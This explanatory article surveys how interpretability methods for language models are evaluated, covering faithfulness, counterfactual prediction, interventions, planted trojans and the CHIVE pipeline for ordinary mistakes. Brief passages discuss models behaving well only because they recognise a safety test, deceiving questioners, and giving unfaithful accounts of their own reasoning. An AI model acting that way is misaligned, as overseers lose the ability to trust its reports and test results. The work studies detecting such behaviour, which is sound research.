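# What Interpretability Methods Should Be Tested Against

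## What is an explanation of a model's behaviour, and why is it hard to check?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a model behaves as it does, usually by looking at the computation inside it. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, which take in and produce text. Their developers choose the training data and procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the model follows. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the process to growing a plant, because people set the conditions but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. When such a model makes a mistake, Amodei writes, nobody knows precisely why.

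Suppose a user pastes in a recipe that serves four and asks how much flour it needs for six. The recipe lists 200 grams of flour and 400 grams of tomatoes. The right answer is 300 grams, but the model answers 400. One explanation is that the model doubled the recipe, since doubling is the most common way people scale recipes. Another is that it copied the quantity of tomatoes. Both explanations fit the answer, and a reader who heard only one would probably be satisfied. Telling them apart requires changing the recipe. If the recipe instead lists 700 grams of tomatoes and the model answers 700, it copied the quantity of tomatoes. If it still answers 400, doubling remains a possible explanation.

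The explanation "It copied the tomatoes" points to something in the input. A researcher might instead want to know how the number reached the answer inside the model, or what in the training data made the model prone to the mistake. All of these explanations can be true at once. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found signs inside the model that it was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before any Russian appeared. They suspected faulty training data, and later found examples that paired the English translation of a prompt with a reply in the original language.

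Researchers differ in how much they choose to require of an explanation. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) take understanding a model's decisions to mean being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) require only a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, without an account of the internal computation or the training data. By that standard, the tomato story is a complete explanation if it is true.

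### Weights, activations and access

A language model is a very large collection of numbers. Training sets some of them, called weights, which then stay the same for every user and every question. The model computes others, called activations, afresh for each input as it produces its output. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and works through it in layers. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers (a vector) for the next layer to work on. Editing the tomatoes would change our recipe model's activations but not its weights.

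We usually can't look up a single number in a model that stands for tomatoes, because a single unit of the network, called a "neuron", tends to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, which *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) also adopts, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so there are too few for each concept to have its own. Researchers call this superposition, and several of the tools below are designed to get around it.

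Investigators differ in how much of a model they can access. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs, which is enough for the tomato edit. White-box access also lets them read the activations or the weights, and change them in the middle of a computation to see whether the output changes. Such a change is called an intervention. For example, steering pushes an activation in a chosen direction, and activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different input.

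### What the main tools take in and give out

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. The parts are often the words of the prompt, though *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) also lists methods that score internal components or items of training data. For the recipe, one would check whether the "400" in front of "tomatoes" gets a high score.

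A probe is a small classifier. Researchers collect activations from inputs they have labelled, such as true and false statements, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. The trained probe can then guess the label from an activation. The logit lens, which needs no labels, takes an activation from a middle layer and feeds it straight into the model's last step, which turns an activation into a ranking of possible next words. This shows which words the model would rank highest if it stopped at that layer. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the logit lens to show how a prediction changes from layer to layer.

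A sparse autoencoder (SAE) likewise takes an activation and returns a handful of active "features" from a dictionary that may hold millions. It is trained only to rebuild the activation from few entries. A person or another model then labels a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model this way, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the dictionaries have large gaps.

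Circuit tracing takes a prompt and the model's response and produces an attribution graph, a diagram whose nodes are features and whose arrows show how strongly one feature drives another. The graph describes a "replacement model", a more readable stand-in that researchers train to imitate the original, so Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis about the original model. They report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding a circuit also takes a few hours of human effort, even when the prompt has only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

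Two newer tools give their output in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model that accepts activations as input alongside text. For example, an investigator can supply three activations from a film review with the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" and get an answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples whose answers they could take from the source text. These included questions about the instructions a model was working under, or the words just before and after a passage.

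A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) takes an activation as input, without a question about it. One adapted copy of the target model, the verbalizer, writes a description of the activation. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only that description and is trained to rebuild the activation from it. Training minimises the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt version *ĥ*. The usual score divides this average by the error of always guessing the mean activation, then subtracts the result from one, so 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than the guess. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained reached 0.6 to 0.8. This objective doesn't require the description to be readable, or even related to the activation's meaning. The descriptions stay in fluent English because the researchers first train both copies on written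 summaries of text and penalise the verbalizer for drifting away from that style.

The easiest explanation to get is the model's own account. A researcher can ask the model why it gave an answer, or read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Both methods require only black-box access.

### Plausible and faithful

The trouble with explanations is easiest to see in the model's own account of its behaviour. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. When asked how it got there, it describes the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation and found that one path estimated the sum, another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. The school method would also have given 95, so the answer doesn't reveal that the model's explanation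 is wrong. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to do sums separately, without such explanations to guide it.

An explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that an explanation's fluency and coherence affect only its plausibility. According to *State over Tokens* (2025), a model's written reasoning may give a valid route to the answer that is not the one the model took, and may leave out factors that affected the result.

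Neither property depends on whether the answer was right. "I read the wrong line of the recipe" could be an entirely faithful and useful explanation of a wrong answer. Smooth justifications of wrong answers should worry people more, because readers are poor at catching them. Drawing on earlier experiments, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reports that people often find a model's explanation persuasive even when the answer it supports is incorrect. Human approval is therefore a weak test of an explanation, and perhaps weakest for tools that write fluently.

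### What a model represents and what moves its output

Suppose that a tool, applied to the recipe model just before it answers, returns "tomatoes, 400 grams". The tomatoes are in the recipe, so the model may well carry them in its activations whether or not they influenced its answer about the flour. The tool's output can therefore be right about what the model represents without identifying a cause of the answer. To call the tomatoes a cause is to claim that the answer would have been different without that information.

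Tools that only read activations mostly supply the first kind. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes detect correlations in the activations and do not identify causal variables. NLAs have a similar gap. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues examined NLA output for cases where a specific prompt edit changed the model's behaviour. The output of the tools they studied nearly always mentioned both the edited content and the behaviour, but the NLA descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of these cases, so readers have to infer the causal link themselves.

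Showing that a feature helps cause a model's output, rather than merely being present, normally takes an intervention. The standard example starts from the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The attribution graph showed features for Texas becoming active in between. Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The swap should have had no effect if the Texas features played no part in producing the answer, so the result supports the explanation. The explanation was still incomplete, because the same graph also contained a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

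Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that NLAs do not undergo this kind of test. They imagine a description with two halves. The first lists apologetic words that trigger the state, such as "sorry", and the second interprets the state as a decision by the model to break bad news gently. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second half, or replacing it with a false account that lies equally close to the activation, would hardly change the score. A high score shows that a description *identifies* a state, but not that it gets the state's role right.

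Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer evidence on the other side. They deleted single claims from NLA descriptions and found that losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one. However, the trend was noisy and covered only claims about the input text, the half of the description that nobody disputes. Their better evidence comes from interventions. In one, an NLA description suggested that the model was planning to end a line of verse on "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. So NLA descriptions can pick out states that affect the output, but the reconstruction score alone could not have shown this. Šekrst and Geld seem to be right on the narrow point of what the score can establish.

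### Where the answer is missing

The recipe case doesn't require an interpretability tool, because editing the mention of tomatoes takes a minute and answers the question better than any reading of activations would.

People want these tools for a different kind of case. Suppose a model behaves impeccably in a safety test, but may have done so only because it recognised the test. Asking the model is of limited use, since it may be deceptive; Amodei likens this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. In principle one could edit the prompt to make the scenario more realistic and see whether the good behaviour lasts, but this may not work either. Samuel Marks, commenting on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, gives the example of a test that offers a model the chance to kill a person, and doubts that anyone could easily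 make it look real. An NLA might still produce a report that the model took the scenario for a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they have no ground truth to check such a report against, because nobody can observe what the model believed.

Their general advice is to treat NLA output as a source of hypotheses and confirm them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this is sound "exactly where it is least needed". Other means exist for ordinary behaviour, but they may not exist for a hidden objective in a model already in use, and the hypothesis then stays unconfirmed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, who build and test such tools, describe the same problem: interpretability is most needed where no other method can check the answer, and developers already use it on such questions in the safety reports they publish with new models.

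Researchers can score an interpretability method only if they can find the right answer some other way, and when that is easy, they have little need for the method. They therefore test methods on questions they can already answer and hope the results carry over to questions they can't. This means they have to decide which questions to use as tests.

Interpretability methods could be tested on ordinary errors, such as a wrong answer on a benchmark, a bug in a piece of code, or a nonsensical unit in a recipe. Models make these errors on their own, and a researcher can often find out what mattered by changing the prompt and running the model again. The methods could also be tested on safety-relevant behaviour, such as deception, sabotage, or acting differently when tested. Natural examples of this behaviour seldom have a known cause, so researchers often train a behaviour into a model and then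 see whether an investigator can find it without being told what it is.

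## What can an explanation be compared with when the true cause is unknown?

When researchers can't look up the true cause of a model's behaviour, they can check what else should be true if an explanation is true. Suppose a tool attributes the recipe model's wrong answer about the flour to the tomatoes. If that explanation is correct, changing the quantity of tomatoes should change the answer, and so should erasing the tomatoes from the model's activations. Someone who knows the tomatoes affect the answer should also be better at guessing the model's answers on other recipes. These checks are proxy tests, meaning that they stand in for a direct test of the cause, and a useless explanation can sometimes pass them.

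### Predicting what the model does on changed inputs

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that people in Morocco seldom eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer yes for pork belly too, but it answered no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would behave.

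This explanation lacked counterfactual simulatability, meaning it didn't help a reader predict the model's answers on changed versions of the input, called counterfactuals. To measure this, Chen and colleagues had language models write six or ten counterfactuals for each explanation. Human annotators then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. Precision is the share of these implied answers that the model gave. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the counterfactuals that the explanation implies an answer for, so an explanation that applies only to near copies of the original question scores low.

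Chen and colleagues also forced the model to justify the answer it had not chosen, to test whether precision could be used to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Normal explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached about 80% on questions with two possible answers, which they consider low. Precision also did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanation, which is another reason not to use human approval as the test.

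A precision of 80% is hard to interpret on its own, because the predictor may be right without using the explanation. Most people would guess that a model would say penguins can't fly, whatever explanation they had just read. The usual remedy is to make the prediction twice. In the protocol of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor is first given the original input, the model's answer and the changed input, and then the explanation as well. The improvement in the predictions is the explanation's uplift. The predictor can be a person or another language model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both. Karvonen and colleagues measure interpretability tools in the same way, against a predictor that is given only the transcript.

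Suppose a predictor looks at 100 edited recipes and gets 70 of the model's answers right. Given the tomato explanation, it gets 85 right, so the uplift is 15 percentage points. A predictor that already got 90 right could have gained at most 10 points, which makes raw uplift hard to compare between tests. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide it by the room for improvement:

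normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the recipes, the score is (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5, so the explanation removed half of the predictor's errors. A score of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues used this to score the explanations that 18 models gave of their own answers. The questions had two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and the counterfactual changed at most two details of the case. Five models, at least three of them also among the 18, made the predictions. Every model's explanations made the predictions more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 36.5% after normalising. Even a perfect explanation would not have reached 100%, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different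 runs. For one model, Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have scored 77.8%.

Some explanations can be very bad even when explanations help on average. In roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 made the car swerve.

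Mayne and colleagues tested how much of the uplift comes from the explanation being true of this particular model. They swapped each explanation for one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell only a little, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude 4.5 models. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But about nine-tenths of the gain remained even though the model writing the explanation had no access to the target model's internals. The borrowed explanations may well have been largely right, since different models probably weigh a patient's age and chest pain in similar ways. Even so, a score of 30% on this test would be very little evidence for a new interpretability tool unless someone had also tried the swap.

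Explanations can also make predictors more consistent without making them more accurate. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of planned experiments rather than of models, but the same problem arises. An AI agent explained why a change to a machine-learning system should help, and another model forecast the result twice. On a set of tasks about predicting how molecules behave in toxicity tests, adding the explanation cut the gap between the two forecasts by 64.5%, but the average error barely changed, from 0.0206 to 0.0204. An explanation borrowed from a near-identical experiment did about as well on both measures. In a separate check, the researchers' own description of a known mechanism lowered the error by 2.6 percentage points, which showed that the forecaster could use a good explanation. A test that finds no improvement needs a check like this, because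 the predictor might otherwise be unable to use even a good explanation.

The choice of counterfactuals also affects what the test measures. Suppose a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. Chen and colleagues point out that asking it next about a pea and a dollar bill mostly tests whether the predictor knows what the model believes a dollar bill weighs. Edits that are too similar to each other, on the other hand, can't distinguish between rival explanations. If tomatoes always come second in the list of ingredients, "it copies the tomatoes" and "it copies the second ingredient" predict the same answers and get the same uplift, but reordering the list would distinguish them.

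Some wrong explanations can't be detected by editing the input, whichever edits are chosen. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it adds by carrying the one gives the same sums as the method it really uses, so changing the numbers won't reveal the error as long as the model adds correctly. Uplift shows that an explanation contained information about the model's behavior that the predictor lacked, which may be enough for someone who only wants to know what the model will do next.

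### Changing the supposed cause

A more direct test of a supposed cause is to change it and see whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately excluded such interventions from their prediction test by using tools that could read activations but not alter them. A predictor that could intervene might run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. This concern doesn't apply to someone who already has an explanation and runs the experiment to check it.

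Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, used interventions on activations to score explanations. If a tool labels a feature "references to Paris", strengthening the feature should make the model write about Paris. The intervention success rate measures how reliably this happens. The researchers tested ten simple topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco, on 210 open-ended prompts and four fairly small models. They also graded the text's coherence, because a model that only repeats the word "coffee" has responded to the intervention but is no longer very useful.

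The logit lens and a trained variant of it did best. Sparse autoencoders did worse, probably because their features often carry the wrong label, and probes seemed to have learned spurious correlations. All the methods worked better for some topics and models than for others. The conditions were about the easiest one could choose, and Bhalla and colleagues describe their results as a kind of upper bound.

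Success here shows that a feature *can* produce a behaviour, which is weaker than showing that it did so on a particular occasion. Strengthening "tomatoes" in the recipe model might well make it answer 400 grams even if the original mistake came from doubling the flour. To explain the original mistake, a researcher has to weaken "tomatoes" during the computation that went wrong and see whether the model still answers 400 grams. Lindsey and colleagues came closer to this when they replaced Texas with California, because they changed a step that was already active in the computation they wanted to explain.

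Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe three ways claims based on interventions go wrong. The intervention may change many behaviours at once, so nobody can tell what the feature is for. It may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several different features may also appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. In one case they cite, a feature for refusing requests was found in activations from chat-formatted text but failed to carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

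In their example of a mistaken label, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to pick a gender for the doctor. It picks the masculine "el doctor", and researchers find a neuron that controls the choice. Suppose that in their data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might then stand for "doctor", which would suggest that the model infers gender from profession, or it might stand for "male". Switching it off has the same effect in both cases. A sentence about a male nurse would help distinguish these possibilities, but only someone who had thought of the second one would try it. So an intervention can identify a real cause even when the description people act on is wrong.

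### Replacing a part with a hand-written version

If researchers understand what part of a network does, they should be able to build a substitute for it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Curve Circuits* with InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which some neurons respond to curves at particular angles. They studied how the network assembles these curve detectors from simpler detectors for lines and edges, then set the weights of an artificial version by hand. The artificial neurons responded to synthetic curves of many sizes and angles much as the original ones did.

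In a preliminary experiment they also measured what this did to the whole network. Removing the curve detectors cost 3.3% accuracy, and putting the hand-written version in their place recovered half of the loss. One can write the score as

recovered share = (accuracy with replacement − accuracy with part removed) / (original accuracy − accuracy with part removed)

which is 0.5 here. The hand-written version worked in greyscale and the original in colour, so the missing half may partly reflect unfinished work and not a misunderstanding.

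This test is hard to pass by luck, because a vague explanation such as "these neurons have something to do with curves" doesn't tell anyone which weights to write. But the result needs to be compared with the network's accuracy after the part is removed. If removal lowers accuracy by only 3.3%, a network with a useless replacement could still keep almost all of its accuracy, and that figure alone would make the replacement look excellent. The replacement also has to be something people understand, since a second network trained to imitate the first might recover all the lost accuracy without explaining anything. Even a perfect hand-written substitute doesn't prove that the original worked the same way, because two different programs can compute the same outputs.

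Few explanations are detailed enough to build from. A less demanding method, causal scrubbing, tests what an explanation implies about which differences between inputs don't matter. If the recipe model copies the tomatoes, the quantity of flour shouldn't affect its answer. Researchers can take activations from a recipe with 500 grams of flour, put them into the original computation wherever the explanation implies that flour is irrelevant, and check whether the answer stays the same.

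Researchers often score this by the model's average performance after the swap, but an average can hide errors. If the explanation is wrong, the swap might make the model much worse on half of the inputs and much better on the other half, leaving the average unchanged. Looking at individual inputs would reveal this. A harder problem is that an explanation under which everything matters permits no swaps, so it can't fail the test. Researchers have to judge separately whether an explanation is specific enough to be worth having.

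### Networks in which researchers know the answer

Another approach is to create the cause first. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted bugs in image classifiers and tried to find them with attribution methods, which for images usually produce a heat map of the pixels that mattered. In one test they pasted every bird in the training data onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The classifier trained on these pictures could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when there was no animal in the picture, which confirmed that it had learned to rely on the background. The heat maps did highlight the background.

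Other bugs were harder to find. When the researchers mislabeled 10% of the training pictures, the heat maps for those pictures looked much like the ones from a model trained on the correct labels. They also replaced the weights in a trained network's upper layers with untrained ones. This erased most of what the network had learned, yet several attribution methods produced nearly the same heat maps as before. Those heat maps therefore can't have shown how the upper layers computed the network's output.

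Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to recommend each model. With two of the three attribution methods, the median rating fell from 4 for a normal model to 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With the third, it was 3 for both models. The testers firmly rejected models with other bugs, but mostly because they could see that the predictions were wrong, and the heat maps contributed little. Without the testers' reasons, their ratings could easily have made the heat maps seem responsible for these rejections.

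In the background test, the researchers knew which false cue to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), a follow-up that Adebayo also worked on, found that such methods often help to confirm a false cue that someone already suspects but are poor at revealing an unexpected one. This seriously limits their use for finding problems nobody has thought of.

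*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests whether interpretability methods can help people discover trojans. A trojan is a link between a trigger and a wrong output, which researchers create by tampering with a small part of the training data. The researchers planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. Some triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face. Others were visual styles applied to the whole picture, or ordinary objects. For example, one trojan made the classifier tend to label pictures containing a fork as cicadas.

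They tested nine tools that generate or select images to reveal what causes an output. For each trojan, 100 people looked at a tool's images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Averaged over the trojans, no single tool helped people find the right trigger more than half of the time, and none succeeded with the visual styles. Showing people the images from all nine tools together gave the best results, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

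Casper and colleagues gave 16 attribution methods an easier task, which was to highlight the trigger in pictures that already contained it. Most struggled to do better than an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines and doesn't use the classifier. Without this baseline, a heat map that outlines a brightly coloured patch could be mistaken for a successful explanation, even though the edge detector outlines the patch too.

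Multiple choice makes the task easier than real debugging, where there is no list of eight possible triggers to choose from. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes a later competition that added four trojans whose triggers were kept secret until the end, and entrants had to guess them. Trojans may still be unusually easy to find, because planting one tends to create a very strong link between trigger and response. Casper and colleagues therefore doubt that finding a trojan proves much about finding ordinary bugs, and they are unsure how strongly failing to find one should count against a tool. The competition's organisers call trojans a basic sanity check, which seems about right. Auditing games apply the same idea to behaviour planted in a language model.

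Researchers who plant a bug in a network know what they added, but not how the rest of the network works. To know every step, they can write a program and compile it into a network's weights. Casper and colleagues suggest reverse-engineering such networks as a further benchmark. Researchers can then detect a wrong step in an explanation even when the explanation predicts the network's output correctly. But a designed network may not resemble one that learned from data, and a method might do well only because the designed one is tidy.

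### Beating the best rival at a practical task

None of these tests measures whether an explanation is useful. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, proposes judging interpretability research by whether it leads to decisions people would not otherwise have made, and to benefits outside interpretability. The paper rates work on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from "could inform safety research" at the bottom to full instructions at the top. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works.

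Orgad and colleagues also want the action to beat standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, to work on realistic models and data, and to leave the model's other abilities intact. Interpretability tools have often failed to beat the standard alternatives. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods. Bhalla and colleagues independently found that asking for a topic in the prompt worked better than editing activations, which tended to make the text less coherent.

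Lee and colleagues also describe two successes. The first is Sieve, a set of sparse autoencoders trained on code. Strengthening its features for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, improved a model's performance on examples that needed regular expressions. The second is a type of medical classifier that estimates concepts chosen by experts and then bases a diagnosis on them. In a study of knee X-rays, the final predictions improved significantly when experts corrected the estimated concepts. This kind of explanation is part of the model's design, and it depends on a list of concepts that may not suit another disease.

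Practical success is good evidence that a method is worth using but weaker evidence that its explanations are true. Strengthening a feature could improve a model even if the feature's label is wrong. An investigator with a tool might also do better because the tool makes them spend longer on the case, so the comparison should give the rival the same time and access. A true explanation, meanwhile, may not suggest anything to do. Orgad and colleagues accept this and do not ask every exploratory study to produce a practical result. Researchers disagree about which tasks should count as practical.

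### Proposals for a shared standard

Several proposals from 2026 concern the form a claim should take before anyone tests it. Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, each for a different use. A claim about the cause of a known error has to be falsifiable, or nobody can tell whether the proposed repair addresses that cause. A claim that a model gets the right answer for a bad reason has to be reproducible, since there is no visible error to confirm it. An explanation meant to help with mistakes the model hasn't yet made should predict which inputs will cause them.

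*Position* (2026) has a similar checklist, which also requires authors to define precisely what they mean by an explanation and to choose a test that matches the definition. How to falsify a claim depends on what kind of claim it is. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) distinguishes mathematical properties of a model, which one can check by analysis, from claims about which tasks a type of model can't solve, which need controlled benchmarks. A claim that people can predict the model's behaviour needs an experiment with people. Authors could avoid much confusion by stating which kind of claim they are making, because a mathematical result about a model doesn't show whether its users understand it.

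Reproducibility may currently be the hardest of these requirements to meet. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines how evidence about circuits changes when researchers vary their analysis in defensible ways, and reports a flip rate of 0.73. Agreeing on a single metric, the most influential of these choices, would reduce that rate by only 0.14. Researchers who find a convincing circuit after running one analysis would not see this variation. An explanation that disappears under an equally reasonable analysis is poor evidence, even if it passed an intervention test the first time.

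Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, take the demand for prediction literally and turn the explanation itself into a predictor. Their method suits models that take a table of features as input. Suppose a model predicts house prices, and an explanation consists of one curve for the effect of floor area and another for the effect of age. To predict the price of a new house, one reads its value off each curve and adds them up:

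*g*(*x*) = *a* + *c*₁(*x*₁) + *c*₂(*x*₂) + …

Here *x*₁ is the floor area, *c*₁ is its curve, and *a* is a constant that sets the overall level. The score measures how closely *g* matches the model's outputs on houses not used to make the explanation, with 1 for a perfect match. Only the constant is adjusted to improve the fit. This matters because a capable predictor can work out things the explanation didn't contain, as the language models in the earlier tests might, and the explanation would then get credit for the predictor's ability.

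This test is narrower. It measures what adding up the curves can recover, which may differ from what a person would understand, and it doesn't apply to free-text explanations. It also doesn't identify one method as best for all data. Partial dependence plots, which show the model's average output as one feature varies, give the best possible sum of curves when the features are independent of each other. This isn't guaranteed when features depend on each other, as floor area and number of rooms do. Another method, SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features, did better on such data.

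Selbæk and Hammer also damaged explanations by known amounts and checked whether six measures of quality detected the damage. Some established measures did not. Infidelity did not detect that an explanation's contents had been shuffled, and complexity and sparseness gave the damaged explanation a better score than the intact one. Those last two measures give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, whether or not the model uses them. Anyone who proposes a new standard could run this check with little effort. Chen and colleagues' forced explanations served much the same purpose.

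The standards catch different faults, so an explanation that passes one can fail another.

| Standard | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on changed inputs, scored by uplift | Explanations that mislead a predictor or add nothing to what it could already guess | A wrong mechanism that implies the same behaviour; generic explanations, unless researchers also try swapped ones |
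| Intervention on the supposed cause | Features that appear alongside a behaviour but do not affect it | A wrong description of a real cause; other causes of the same behaviour |
| Replacement with a hand-written version | Explanations too vague to build from, or that leave out steps the network needs | A different mechanism with the same outputs; errors in a part that hardly affects the score |
| Known mechanism or planted bug | Methods that miss a cause the researchers put there, or that ignore the model altogether | Whether the method would find a weaker or unexpected cause that arose in normal training |
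| Practical task against the best rival | Methods that give no advantage over prompting, fine-tuning or reading the data | Whether the explanation is true, or whether the benefit came from something else |

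## Do interpretability tools help explain a model's ordinary mistakes?

Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, makes a strange mistake when it explains a certain 50-line script for a rain animation. The script contains this function, which picks a random whole number:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` returns a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies that number by 10, rounds down to get a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result can be any whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually works through these steps correctly but then gives the range as 2 to 9.

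Karvonen and colleagues found this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The names seem to have misled Gemma, since one would expect a function with a max and a min to return something between them.

Other edits support this explanation. Gemma made the mistake 57% of the time when the parameters were named `upper` and `lower`, which also suggest a range, and about 10% of the time when they were named `multiplier` and `offset`. Removing the rest of the script made little difference. Adding a comment that explained what the two parameters do helped surprisingly little, and Gemma still got the range wrong 73% of the time.

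None of this required access to Gemma's activations. An interpretability tool would be useful here if it could point to the names without anyone having to run the edits.

### How CHIVE collects behaviours and tests their causes

This mistake, which nobody planted, was found by CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated pipeline that Karvonen and colleagues published in August 2026. CHIVE's four steps are sample, screen, investigate and verify.

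In the first step, the target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. About nine in ten prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 then screens the responses for unexpected behaviour. When it finds some, it writes a yes-or-no question to check whether a given response shows the behaviour. For `randomNum`, the question is roughly whether the response treats `max` as the top of the range. The question stays the same for the rest of the investigation, so the rates before and after an edit are comparable.

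Next, an agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. It runs 10 to 15 such experiments, trying both to support the main explanation and to refute rival ones. Finally, a judge model rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation on a scale from 1 to 10. The pipeline keeps investigations whose five scores average at least 8.

The behaviours it finds include both mistakes and odd choices. One model replaced a user's data with a sine wave when converting code to MATLAB, a programming language. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript. Another model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

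The agent's written explanations are often compelling, but Karvonen and colleagues expect many of them to be partly wrong, so they use the measured results of the edits as the answer key instead. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false if it changed the rate by at most 15.

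Renaming the parameters of `randomNum` changed the rate by 83 points, so that claim is true. Removing the rest of the script raised it only from 87% to 93%, so the same claim about that edit would be false. Asking Gemma to look for bugs lowered the rate to 43%, a change of 44 points. This falls between the two thresholds, so the edit could not be used for a true or a false claim. The false claims are hard to dismiss at a glance because each describes an edit that the agent thought might matter. Filtering for quality left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

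### Tools against a plain reading of the transcript

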